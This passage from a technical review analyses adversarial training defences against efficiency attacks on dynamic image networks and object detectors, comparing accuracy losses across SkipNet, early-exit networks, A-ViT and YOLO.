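Chen and colleagues found that the size term in the generator's loss was about a thousand times larger than the computation term. The changes had a length of about 9.5, so the computation term must have been around 0.01, and the program can't have measured computation in millions of FLOPs. It may have used billions of FLOPs or a fraction of the full computation. Whether the retraining program used the same scale is unknown.

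The article also omits the length and learning rate of the retraining, although it gives both for the generator (at most 100 passes through the data, at a rate of 0.0001). It does not specify which parts of each network the retraining changed. This matters especially for BlockDrop, where a separate policy network chooses the blocks, and Wu and colleagues had to train that network in stages to get good accuracy. The article links to a public code repository, which may record some of these settings.

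The table gives a single number for each result and doesn't show how much it would vary if the retraining started from a different random seed. All five retrainings ended in collapse, so an unlucky run is an unlikely explanation. But they all used the same method and probably the same program, so an error in either could have affected all five.

Chen and colleagues could have checked for such an error with a control run that retrained each network with the same program and settings, but on unaltered images only and without the cost-matching term. If accuracy had collapsed there too, the altered images could not have been the cause. They also report no results for different values of β, so each network has only one result before retraining and one after. That is too little to show a trade-off in the usual sense, where giving up some robustness to efficiency attacks would bring back some accuracy.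 A β ten times larger might have preserved most of SkipNet's accuracy with somewhat higher I-FLOPs, or it might have changed nothing.

Two other measurements are missing: accuracy on the altered images after retraining, which the loss was also meant to protect, and the result of a new attack on the retrained networks.

### Later work

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment by late 2026. The 2025 survey by Rathnasuriya and colleagues was the most natural place for one, since it shares three of DeepPerform's four authors and includes new tests of defences, but it did not test retraining. It tested a detector and two ways of cleaning up images, JPEG compression and smoothing, against attacks on image captioning, early-exit classifiers and object tracking. The survey's conference slides cite DeepPerform's phone-battery measurements as evidence of real-world harm.

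Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025) summarise the same tests in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*. The new defences they plan include better input checks, limits on execution and monitoring of energy use, but not adversarial training.

By September 2026, retraining against efficiency attacks had become a research topic, though mostly for other kinds of model. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) discuss robust training for object detectors and early-exit text classifiers. They describe DeepPerform as a way to generate test inputs before deployment and do not mention its retraining results in that discussion.

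The adversarial training of an ImageNet SkipNet against the GradMDM attack, described earlier, is the closest thing to a second test on a skipping network. The published results do not include the retrained network's accuracy, so they can't confirm or contradict the collapse.

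## Why accuracy fell: the competing explanations

Chen and colleagues report the collapse in accuracy without explaining it. Five causes are plausible: the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, a badly scaled loss, gates that learn to ignore the image, interference between the gates and the classifier, and poor gradients through the gates. Researchers have studied the trade-off closely, but for attacks that change a network's predictions rather than the amount of computation it uses. The other four are inferences from the printed loss function and published figures, and nobody has tested them on this experiment. Several could be true at once. A badly scaled loss, for example, does harm only if the cost-matching term can somehow damage the classifier.

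### The usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple two-class problem in which robust training has to lower accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Many weak features each equal η·y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of one feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

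An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the expected average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03 for an example labelled +1. The accuracy of a classifier that relies on those features then falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. Robust training discards the weak features and keeps the strong one, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack, about five percentage points below the first classifier's accuracy on clean data.

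Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this cost on their problem. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so one with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19% under attack. This limit holds for any amount of training data. On real images, they found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy even when the training batches included unaltered images, as the batches in Chen and colleagues' retraining did.

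Others dispute how far the example applies to images. According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), the attacker in the example does not produce proper adversarial inputs, because the attack can change the correct label. When the strong feature already points to the wrong class, reversing the weak ones makes that class the more likely label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in standard test sets are rarely close enough to force a trade-off, and concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". On that view, current training methods cause the accuracy losses seen in practice.

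A more general account comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into two parts:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

R_nat is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. R_bdy, the boundary error, is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could push into another class. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

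minimise E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′) ÷ λ) ]

Here f(x) is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and φ is a penalty that shrinks as its argument grows. The left-hand term rewards correct predictions on original images, and the right-hand term penalises predictions that change on the altered image x′. A larger λ gives more weight to accuracy.

A toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows how far λ can move the result. They divide a line into narrow bands with alternating labels, each as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points but is wrong on every point under attack, because the attacker can push each one into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. TRADES approaches the perfect classifier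 as λ grows and the constant one as λ shrinks. The retraining loss for SkipNet has a similar form, but uses a difference in FLOPs instead of a difference in predictions. Increasing its β also favours accuracy.

On real images, the trade-off is usually much smaller than the collapse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Under the standard per-pixel limit of 8 steps out of 255, the CIFAR-10 networks averaged 7.59 percentage points lower accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and the largest loss was 15.76 points. The least accurate of all 98 networks in that group had a clean accuracy of 44.73%. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 17.47 points and the largest was 34.48, compared with losses of 59 points for RaNet and 51 for DeepShallow after retraining.

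SkipNet is smaller than most of those networks, and small networks tend to lose more accuracy. The table therefore includes an 18-layer network from *Robust Alignment* (2026) and a 38-layer one from *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020). The row with the doubled limit comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). All the figures are for CIFAR-10, but Hu and colleagues tested with a weaker attack than the other papers did.

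| Network | Per-pixel limit in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network in *VanillaBench* | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Average of 98 networks in *VanillaBench* | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| 18-layer residual network | 8/255 | 81.11% | 50.09% |
| 38-layer residual network | 8/255 | 83.62% | 42.29% |
| Wide 28-layer residual network | 16/255 | 58.43% | 25.89% |
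| SkipNet after retraining | none; combined limit of 10 | 13.67% | not reported |

An ordinary 38-layer residual network scored 92.50% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so the trade-off cost a network of that size about nine points.

The strongest argument for blaming the trade-off is the size of the changes. Chen and colleagues' altered images lay about 9.5 from the originals in Euclidean length, and the corresponding limit in *VanillaBench* is 0.5. Larger changes do cost more accuracy. Wei, Zhao and Li (2023), in *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, show that, to a first approximation, adversarial training adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

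L_adv ≈ L(x, y) + α · ε · ‖∂L/∂x‖

The penalty discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in the pixels, and it grows with the limit ε. The approximation is inaccurate for changes as large as these, but the penalty plausibly still grows with ε. In the example by Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who could change features by more than 1 could reverse the strong feature too, leaving the classifier with no reliable feature.

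However, that reasoning applies to attacks that seek the change most harmful to classification. DeepPerform's generator is trained to increase computation, and its loss has no label term. Its changes are also easy to detect. A linear classifier applied to SkipNet's first layer scored 0.9997 out of 1 at separating altered images from originals. A network that can distinguish them could learn to process them differently, and would probably not need to lose features that work on ordinary images.

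A network can resist efficiency attacks without losing accuracy. An ordinary 110-layer residual network runs every block, so an attack can't increase its computation, and it scored 93.60% in Wang and colleagues' tests. If gates also have weak and strong features, a robust gate would judge an image's difficulty less well, and the natural result would be extra computation. The usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy probably accounts for some of SkipNet's loss, perhaps 10 to 20 points and possibly more with changes this large, but not for a fall to near chance.

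### The scale of the cost-matching term

The balance between the cost-matching term and the classification losses depends on β and on the unit in which the program measures computation, and Chen and colleagues report neither. The table shows this balance for the attack's average effect on SkipNet, a rise of about 78 million FLOPs, assuming that the program squares the difference. It treats 336.99 million FLOPs, the most used for any test image, as the full computation, and the row that counts blocks assumes 54 blocks with equal FLOPs. The last column gives the β that would make the cost-matching term equal to the sum of the two classification losses for a network that guesses, about 4.6.

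| Unit of computation | Gap between altered and original image | Cost-matching term | β for equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of FLOPs | 78 | about 6,000 | 1,300 |
| Blocks | 12.5 | 156 | 34 |
| Fraction of full computation | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Billions of FLOPs | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.0013 |

At the start of retraining, the cost-matching term would be larger relative to the classification loss than these figures suggest, because a network that is right 92% of the time has a much lower classification loss than one that guesses.

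If the cost-matching term dominates the loss, training does almost nothing to keep the classifier accurate. The weights can drift to any values that make the network use the same amount of computation on both images. Plain gradient descent would make this worse, because a loss a thousand times larger moves the weights about a thousand times as far in each step. Some optimisers rescale their steps to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues do not say which optimiser they used.

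This explanation fits the collapse of all five networks, since they all used the same loss. If it is right, a larger β should restore accuracy, and I-FLOPs should fall almost to zero because the network is training for little else. But SkipNet's I-FLOPs fell only to 8.07%. If its computation on original images had not changed, the remaining gap was about 20 million FLOPs. With FLOPs counted in millions, that gives a loss term of about 400, still far larger than the classification losses. Training may have stopped too early, the gradients may have been too poor, or the network may have matched its computation on original and adversarial images in the training set but not in the test set.

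The generator's settings also make the most extreme case less likely, since they suggest that the program measured computation in billions of FLOPs or as a fraction of the full computation. If the retraining used the fraction and β was 1, the classification losses would have been about 86 times as large as the cost-matching term, and scale could not explain the collapse. But if the retraining used the fraction with the generator's β of 0.001, the cost-matching term would have been about 12 times as large as the classification losses. This reuse of β is a guess, although it would be an easy mistake because the two settings have the same name. The scale of the loss could therefore explain all of the collapse or none of it, depending on the value of β used in retraining, which is unreported.

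### Gates that ignore the image

The cost-matching term is zero whenever the same gates open for both versions of an image. The simplest way to achieve this is to open the same gates for every image, whether that means all of them, none of them, or a fixed selection. Researchers call such solutions degenerate because they bring the term to zero without achieving its purpose, which is to resist the attack while still saving computation on easy images.

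Degenerate gates don't necessarily reduce accuracy. With every gate open, SkipNet is an ordinary residual network. With a fixed third of its 54 blocks open, six in each of three groups, a 110-layer SkipNet is effectively a 38-layer residual network. Wang and colleagues measured 92.50% accuracy for a 38-layer residual network, only 1.1 points below the 110-layer version. The blocks have to adapt to the selection, as they did in BlockDrop's original training, but the two classification losses used in retraining should have made them adapt.

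Degenerate gating would explain why I-FLOPs fell but would not by itself explain why accuracy fell. It would make good accuracy impossible only if the gates stayed shut for nearly all blocks, and the classification losses should discourage that. The I-FLOPs after retraining also rule out complete degeneracy, but most gates may have settled into a fixed state while a few still responded to the image.

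Degenerate solutions are more dangerous in early-exit networks, because the stopping rule depends on the classifiers' confidence. Such a network can use the same amount of compute on every image by being equally confident about all of them. This is harmless if the early classifiers are never confident and the final classifier still works. But the network could also give every image the same confident answer at the first exit, which would make it no better than chance.

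DeepShallow's accuracy on SVHN is close to that of always answering "1", which looks a little like the harmful version. But altered images still raised its computation, so the images can't all have left at the same exit.

### Features that the gates and the classifier share

SkipNet's recurrent gate has very few weights of its own. It averages each channel of the current features over the whole image, reduces the result to ten numbers, and passes these to a small recurrent network that produces the score. The same features also go into the next block and eventually reach the classifier.

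Training can therefore make the gate scores of two images match by changing either the gate or the layers that produce the features. Gradient descent will change both unless the program prevents it. Suppose one channel responds to fine texture, and the gates open more often when the generator disturbs that texture. Weakening the channel would make the two images use the same amount of compute, but it would also remove information that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs. Tsipras and colleagues describe the same mechanism, except that here the classifier loses a useful feature because changes to it open the gates, even if those changes never cause a misclassification.

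The gates can also harm the classifier by changing which blocks run. When a gate closes, the next block receives the skipped block's input, although it may have learned to work on that block's output. Wang and colleagues suspected this kind of interference when they tried to train SkipNet from scratch with reinforcement learning and labels together. They conjectured that the skipping policy "can over-fit to early features", which limits what the later layers learn.

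Opening gates seems to do little damage. The version of GradMDM with a classification term made SkipNet run nearly all the computation it normally skips, without lowering its accuracy. This is a favourable case because Pan and colleagues chose those images to keep the label, but it shows that SkipNet's blocks can work together when nearly all of them run. The deletion experiments on residual networks suggest that closing gates is riskier, though retraining gives the remaining blocks a chance to adapt.

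BlockDrop is the hardest case for the shared-features explanation. Its separate policy network takes the image directly as input, and the FLOPs depend only on the policy's decisions, so the cost-matching term has no gradient with respect to the main network's weights. If shared features caused the collapse, BlockDrop should have kept more of its accuracy than SkipNet, but it kept less.

This leaves two likely explanations for BlockDrop's loss of accuracy. The policy may have dropped nearly every block, or dropped blocks so erratically that the main network could not adapt. Alternatively, something may have damaged the main network even though only the classification losses were training it, which would suggest an error in the code or its settings. Neither explanation would show that robustness to efficiency attacks is incompatible with accuracy.

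Interference is a more plausible explanation for RaNet and DeepShallow, which have no separate policy and whose exits share nearly all their features with the layers that follow. When Hu and colleagues trained early-exit networks with the same pair of classification losses at every exit but no cost-matching term, accuracy did not collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the altered images in their training came from label attacks and were much closer to the originals, but it suggests that the cost-matching term, or the way the program computed it, may have caused the collapse.

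### Poor gradients through the gates

The retraining program needs a smooth stand-in for the gates' step function, and the usual choice is a sigmoid. For the score of gate i on the altered image, the gradient of the cost-matching term is then

2 · (C(x′) − C(x)) · Wᵢ · σ′(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the gate's raw score before the sigmoid σ, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid at that point, and Wᵢ is the computation in the block. In the earlier four-block example, the whole gap of 20 million FLOPs came from blocks 2 and 4. The formula gives blocks 1 and 3 a gradient as well, although a small change in their scores would not alter the cost. Training can spend many steps moving weights that have nothing to do with the gap, while the gates that matter only change the cost when they cross the threshold.

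The classification losses may cause a more serious problem. If the program treats the gates' decisions as fixed when it computes the gradients of these losses, which is also what causes the lagged gradient in attacks, the labels never influence the gates directly. The gates would then learn only from the cost-matching term, which would not penalize them for closing a block that the network needed to classify the input correctly.

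The rewards in SkipNet's and BlockDrop's original training depended on the answer as well as on the blocks skipped, so they gave the gates that information. The retraining loss contains no such reward. A BlockDrop policy trained only to match amounts of computation could drift towards dropping nearly every block, which would fit its near-chance accuracy. Its I-FLOPs could still be 15.26%, because one extra block is a large percentage of a very small total.

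A skipping network can also fail at test time if it is trained with fractional gate values that are then rounded. This lowered accuracy by 24 points on CIFAR-10 and by even more on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues measured 21.70% with fractional gates and 67.68% without. If Chen and colleagues' stand-in put fractional values into the network's output during retraining, the same mismatch could have removed much of SkipNet's accuracy. It would not explain the whole loss by itself, at least judging by the CIFAR-10 figures, and the article does not say whether the program did this.

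Fractional gates and the missing reward can't explain the results for RaNet or DeepShallow. These networks have no skip gates, and Chen and colleagues do not describe using reinforcement learning to train them. Their stopping rules also use thresholds, so they share the general problem of approximating a step function, but each exit still has a classifier that can learn from the labels as usual. If all five collapses have one cause, it must be something the five retrainings shared, such as the loss, the images or the program. Otherwise, the skipping networks and the early-exit networks failed for different reasons.

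### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Some tests need only the retrained SkipNet, with no further training. One is to force every gate open and measure accuracy again. If accuracy recovers, the blocks still work and the gates were closing the wrong ones. If it stays near 14%, the features or the classifier are probably damaged. Another is to run the network with fractional gate values. High accuracy with these and low accuracy with ordinary gates would confirm the mismatch between training and use. Counting how often each gate opens across the test set would show whether the gates had stopped responding to the image.

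The remaining tests require new training runs. Each should start from the same downloaded SkipNet and change one thing, with several random seeds.

| Training run | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images only, no cost-matching term | If accuracy collapses, the program or its settings are at fault |
| Original and altered images, no cost-matching term | If accuracy collapses here but not in the run above, the altered images are to blame |
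| The same, with changes limited to a length of 0.5 | If accuracy recovers, the size of the changes caused the loss |
| Full loss, computation as a fraction of the total, β from 0.001 to 1,000 | If accuracy rises steadily with β, the scale of the loss was wrong |
| Both classification losses, all gates fixed open | If accuracy stays high, gates that ignore the image are harmless |
| Full loss, with the cost-matching gradient stopped at the gates' inputs | If accuracy recovers, the term was damaging shared features |
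| Full loss, with only the gates free to change | Any loss of accuracy comes from running the wrong blocks |
| Full loss, with the gates trained by reward for correct answers and matched costs | If accuracy recovers, the gates' gradients or the missing reward were at fault |

Each run would need to report accuracy and FLOPs on both original and altered images, and to use a new attack on the finished network.

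BlockDrop allows an even more direct test because its policy network and main network can be separated. Researchers could pair the retrained policy with the original main network, and the original policy with the retrained main network. If accuracy falls only in the first pairing, the retrained policy is choosing the wrong blocks. If it falls only in the second, the damage is in the main network, which the cost-matching term could not affect.

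## Early-exit image classifiers, vision transformers and object detectors

Researchers have also used adversarial training to protect an early-exit classifier, a vision transformer that stops processing parts of the image, and several object detectors from efficiency attacks. None of these models collapsed as SkipNet did. Where researchers measured accuracy on unaltered images, it fell by between 4 and 17 percentage points.

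### The DeepSloth attack

DeepSloth, the attack that Hong and colleagues built for early-exit networks, tries to make every intermediate classifier as unsure as possible. The least confident prediction gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each on CIFAR-10. For an image x, the attack looks for the change v that solves

minimise Σᵢ CE(Fᵢ(x + v), u), with no pixel changing by more than 0.03

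Here Fᵢ is the prediction at exit i, u is the uniform prediction, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The sum leaves out the last exit, because by then the network has done all its computation. The attack takes 30 small gradient steps. (The published update rule adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would push predictions away from uniform.)

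On an early-exit version of VGG-16, the attack reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01. Efficacy is roughly one minus the share of the full computation used, so the network went from using about 23% to about 99%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 13%, but when Hong and colleagues instead aimed for a slightly uneven prediction that favoured the correct class, accuracy was 81% and efficacy was still only 0.02.

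Efficiency attacks can do more practical harm when a small device runs the first part of a network and sends only difficult images to a server. For one such network, Hong and colleagues estimated that the attack raised the average delay on CIFAR-10 from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds per image.

DeepSloth is also fast enough for adversarial training. It altered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 44 seconds, so the 50,000 training images would take less than four minutes. A single change applied to every image is even faster to produce but much weaker, lowering the VGG-16 network's efficacy only to 0.62.

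### Training the exits on DeepSloth images

In 2021, Hong and colleagues published tests of adversarial training on the same kind of network. They first trained an ordinary VGG-16 on images altered by a label attack. They then added the exits and trained these on altered images too, using a different attack for each version of the network. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, and its last two columns are derived from the efficacy scores.

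| Attack used to train the exits | Clean accuracy | Efficacy, original → DeepSloth images | Share of full computation | I-FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 89% | 0.77 → 0.01 | 23% → 99% | 330% |
| Label attack on the final exit | 72% | 0.61 → 0.33 | 39% → 67% | 72% |
| Label attack on all exits together | 72% | 0.53 → 0.32 | 47% → 68% | 45% |
| Label attack on the exit where it does most damage | 72% | 0.57 → 0.32 | 43% → 68% | 58% |
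| DeepSloth | 72% | 0.74 → 0.44 | 26% → 56% | 115% |
| DeepSloth and label attack on the final exit | 73% | 0.61 → 0.33 | 39% → 67% | 72% |

Every defended network lost 16 or 17 points of accuracy, whether or not its exits were trained on DeepSloth images. All of them started from the base network trained on label attacks, and that training probably caused the loss. The experiment didn't test an ordinary base network with exits trained on DeepSloth images, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by defending against efficiency attacks alone.

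The efficacy scores suggest that DeepSloth training did little damage to the exits. Hong and colleagues set each network's confidence thresholds to save as much computation as possible while losing at most 5% of its best accuracy. Damaged exits would have needed stricter thresholds, which would have lowered efficacy on original images, but efficacy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Training the exits on label attacks did more harm, probably because it made them less confident on ordinary images.

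The table also shows that I-FLOPs, the measure Chen and colleagues used for SkipNet, can be misleading. The network whose exits were trained only on DeepSloth images has the highest I-FLOPs of the five defended networks and would rank last by that measure, yet it uses the least computation on both original and attacked images. The network with the lowest I-FLOPs, 45%, uses twice as much computation on original images as the undefended network.

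DeepSloth training is only a partial defence, since the attack still more than doubles the network's computation. The DeepSloth-trained network scored 38% against a label attack on the final exit, as well as any of the others, but 14% against one aimed at all the exits together, compared with 35% for the network trained on that attack. Training on both DeepSloth and label attacks gave almost the same result as training on the label attack alone.

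DeepShallow is the same type of early-exit network, but Chen and colleagues' retraining lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points. The two studies used different datasets and attack images, but also different losses. Hong and colleagues used no cost-matching term and did not need one, because teaching an exit the correct label for a DeepSloth image also makes it more confident about that image, and the computation stops once an exit is confident.

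### Vision transformers that drop parts of the image

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. A 224×224-pixel image typically gives 196 tokens. Every layer updates each token using all the others, so part of the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Since many tokens show only background, several methods save computation by dropping some of them partway through the network.

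A-ViT gives each token a halting score between 0 and 1 at every layer and stops processing the token once its scores add up to a threshold just below 1. In a twelve-layer network, a token with scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35 would stop being processed after the third layer. If an attack lowered its scores to 0.05 per layer, they would add up to only 0.60 by the last layer, so the token would go through all twelve.

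Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, in *SlowFormer*, a conference paper from 2024, attacked A-ViT with a patch, a small square of pixels pasted over one corner of the image. The patch is universal, meaning that the attacker computes it once and then uses it on every image. It covers 64×64 pixels, or 8% of the image. To compute it, the attacker reverses part of A-ViT's own training loss, which has three terms:

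L = L_task + α_d · L_distr + α_p · L_ponder

L_task is the classification loss. L_ponder, the ponder loss, penalises tokens for staying in the network for many layers, and L_distr keeps the pattern of halting scores close to a chosen shape. The patch maximises L_ponder and L_distr together, so tokens stay longer.

On a small A-ViT trained on ImageNet, the patch raised computation from 0.87 to 1.26 GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs), which is what the network uses without token dropping. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 4.7%, but as with DeepSloth, the attack could avoid most of this loss. A patch computed with the classification loss included left accuracy at 68.5% and still removed 92% of the saving from token dropping. By contrast, patches designed only to cause misclassification slightly reduced A-ViT's computation, much as label attacks on all the exits made early-exit networks stop sooner.

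Attacks tailored to each image can do better than a universal patch, which has to work on every image. In *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) compared SlowFormer with DeSparsify, which makes a small change to the whole image. On a larger A-ViT, both attacks removed the entire saving, but DeSparsify lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

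Navaneet and colleagues adapted adversarial training to their patch. They kept a pool of patches and pasted a randomly chosen one onto each training input. Five times per pass through the data, they computed a new patch against the current network and added it to the pool. They trained the network on its original loss with the correct labels. Because that loss includes the ponder term, the training rewarded A-ViT for dropping tokens even when a patch was present, unlike SkipNet's retraining, which had no such reward.

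| A-ViT on ImageNet | Computation | Accuracy | Share of the saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no patch | 0.87 GFLOPs | 71.4% | none |
| Original network, with patch | 1.26 GFLOPs | 4.7% | 100% |
| After adversarial training, with patch | 1.01 GFLOPs | 65.8% | 34% |
| After adversarial training, no patch | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The missing last row would show how much the training reduced accuracy on clean images. The supplement to *SlowFormer* (2024) gives more training settings but not these results. A collapse is very unlikely, because the defended network correctly classified 65.8% of patched images in a test with 1,000 classes, and it would be surprising if it did much worse without a patch. A patch of random pixels lowered the original network's accuracy by only 0.6 points, so covering the corner does little harm. The loss of clean accuracy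 was therefore probably no more than about 6 points.

The effect on computation is less clear, because the 34% is relative to the original network's 0.87 GFLOPs. If the defended network also uses 0.87 GFLOPs on unpatched images, the attack raises its computation by 16%. If it uses 0.95, the attack adds only 6%, but the training has removed a fifth of the saving even on unpatched images. Either way, the defended network under attack uses 20% less computation than one that keeps every token. Navaneet and colleagues also don't say whether they computed a new patch against the finished network for this test. An old patch would probably be weaker, as they found that patches don't transfer well between models.

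Adversarial training for these networks does not seem to have advanced much since then. In August 2026, Goyal and colleagues found no dedicated defence against either attack beyond what the two original papers had suggested, and the SlowFormer experiment was the only adversarial training among the results they compared. (Their table labels the defended network ViT-Small, but the figures are for ViT-Tiny.) They warn that such training can reduce the compute saved on ordinary images and that nobody has systematically optimised the trade-off.

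### Object detectors and phantom objects

An object detector finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. It usually proposes many overlapping boxes for the same object, so a later step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. This step keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with those that remain. When there are many boxes, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of their number.

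The neural network does the same amount of computation on every image, so the attack makes it report objects that are not there, which gives the later step more boxes to process. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) did this with a single change that works on many images and still lets the detector find the real objects. *Overload* (2023) criticises earlier attacks of this kind for needing the gradient of the overlap between every pair of boxes, which takes a lot of computation. Its own attack concentrates on raising the boxes' confidence.

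Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, defended against these attacks with an adversarial training method called Underload. They used YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors whose training loss already includes an objectness term. This term penalises low confidence where there is an object and high confidence where there is none. It therefore penalises the phantom objects that create extra work for the later step, so the loss needs no separate term for computation.

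Underload creates its training images by attacking the objectness term directly. To check that this resembles a real efficiency attack, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the detector's outputs under the two attacks. The similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95 for most images, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. For an attack on the classification term, it was between 0 and 0.2.

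Phantom objects appear most easily in the background, so Underload uses a mask to keep most of the changes away from real objects. The mask's size controls the trade-off between precision on clean images and precision under attack. When Wang, Wang and colleagues enlarged the mask from 10% to 150% of the objects' size, clean precision rose steadily, but precision under attack peaked when the mask was about 90% of the objects' size.

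The method also links training to the speed of the hardware. If |C| is the number of boxes that reach the later step, the detector keeps up with the camera as long as

a·|C|² + b·|C| < T − T_network

T is the time available per frame, which is 33.3 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and T_network is the time the neural network takes. The constants a and b depend on the processor and on how fast it moves data. Training aims to keep the number of boxes below this limit. (The published solution for the largest allowed |C| has a sign error, which would permit fewer boxes when more time is available.)

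The table shows results for two YOLO versions on VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and BDD, which contains driving scenes. The measure is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Detector and dataset | Clean, before training | Clean, after | Under Overload, before | Under Overload, after |
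|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| YOLOv5s, BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, VOC | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| YOLOv8s, BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The article highlights YOLOv5s's 4.4-point loss of precision on VOC, but that is the smallest of nine losses. The same detector had the largest, 16.1 points, on driving scenes, where a slow detector would matter most. YOLOv3-tiny, an older and smaller version, lost between 7.3 and 12.1 points. Its loss on the BDD driving dataset was 40% of its original precision.

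Part of the accuracy loss depends on the training method. Two earlier forms of adversarial training, designed to defend against attacks on a detector's accuracy, lowered YOLOv5s's clean precision on VOC by 15.6 and 17.4 points, and the resulting detectors were less precise under the Overload attack than the detector trained with Underload. On BDD, however, all three methods had clean precision within a point of each other, so Underload's focus on the background gave little advantage there.

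Adversarial training in Underload restored the detectors' speed under attack almost completely. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, one optimised version of YOLOv5s took 19.2 milliseconds per unaltered image before this training and 87.7 under attack. Afterwards it took 20.0 milliseconds on unaltered images and 19.9 under attack. A slower baseline on unaltered images can't explain this improvement, though it may explain much of the fall in BlockDrop's I-FLOPs.

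Overload raised the time YOLOv8s took on the same device only from 18.2 to 21.7 milliseconds, so there was little speed to restore. The attack mainly hurt this detector's accuracy, cutting its precision on VOC from 82.5 to 7.7.

The threat to other detectors may also be smaller than the attack papers suggest. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four such attacks on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of detections. A developer might therefore get enough protection without giving up 4 to 16 points of precision.

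### Differences from the SkipNet retraining

SkipNet lost 85% of its original accuracy, which left it close to guessing. The largest relative loss among the detectors was 40%, and they still found objects of every kind. On VOC, Underload reduced YOLOv5s's precision for bicycles by only 0.1 points, and Wang, Wang and colleagues found no category with an unusually large loss. The early-exit network lost about as many points as small networks can lose in ordinary adversarial training.

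| Network | How the training loss treats computation | Largest change to training images | Loss on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | penalises a difference between altered and original image | combined length of 10 | 79 points |
| Early-exit VGG-16 | no separate term | about 8 steps out of 255 per pixel | 17 points, probably from the base network |
| A-ViT | penalises tokens that stay for many layers | patch over 8% of the image | not reported, probably under 6 points |
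| YOLO detectors | no separate term | 1 step out of 255 per pixel | 4 to 16 points |

Only the experiment that collapsed used the cost-matching term, which fits the suspicion that the term, or how the program computed it, caused the collapse. But Underload also trained on much smaller changes, so we can't attribute the detectors' milder accuracy losses to the loss function alone.

Underload resisted much larger image changes than those used in its training. The test attacks had an L2 norm of up to 70. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and images are YOLO's usual 640×640 pixels, an attack of that size, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 16 of 255 brightness levels. Chen and colleagues might also have been able to train SkipNet on much smaller changes than those they wanted it to resist.

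The early-exit network and the detectors had an advantage over SkipNet because their correct outputs tend to take less computation. A confident exit stops the computation, and a detector without false objects has fewer boxes to process. SkipNet can classify an image correctly while running every block, so training on the labels does not teach its gates to skip.

A-ViT is a closer comparison to SkipNet because its halting scores resemble gate scores, and it too can give the right answer while processing every token. It kept most of its accuracy under attack after training on a loss that rewarded both correct labels and early halting. Chen and colleagues did not try the equivalent for SkipNet, which would be to repeat its original reinforcement-learning stage on altered images, with rewards for skipping blocks and for correct answers.

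## Text classifiers with early exits

In the image experiments, adversarial training against efficiency attacks reduced accuracy, but the networks kept much of their computational savings. In the most thorough test on text, from 2023, the retrained classifiers usually kept their accuracy but stopped saving computation.

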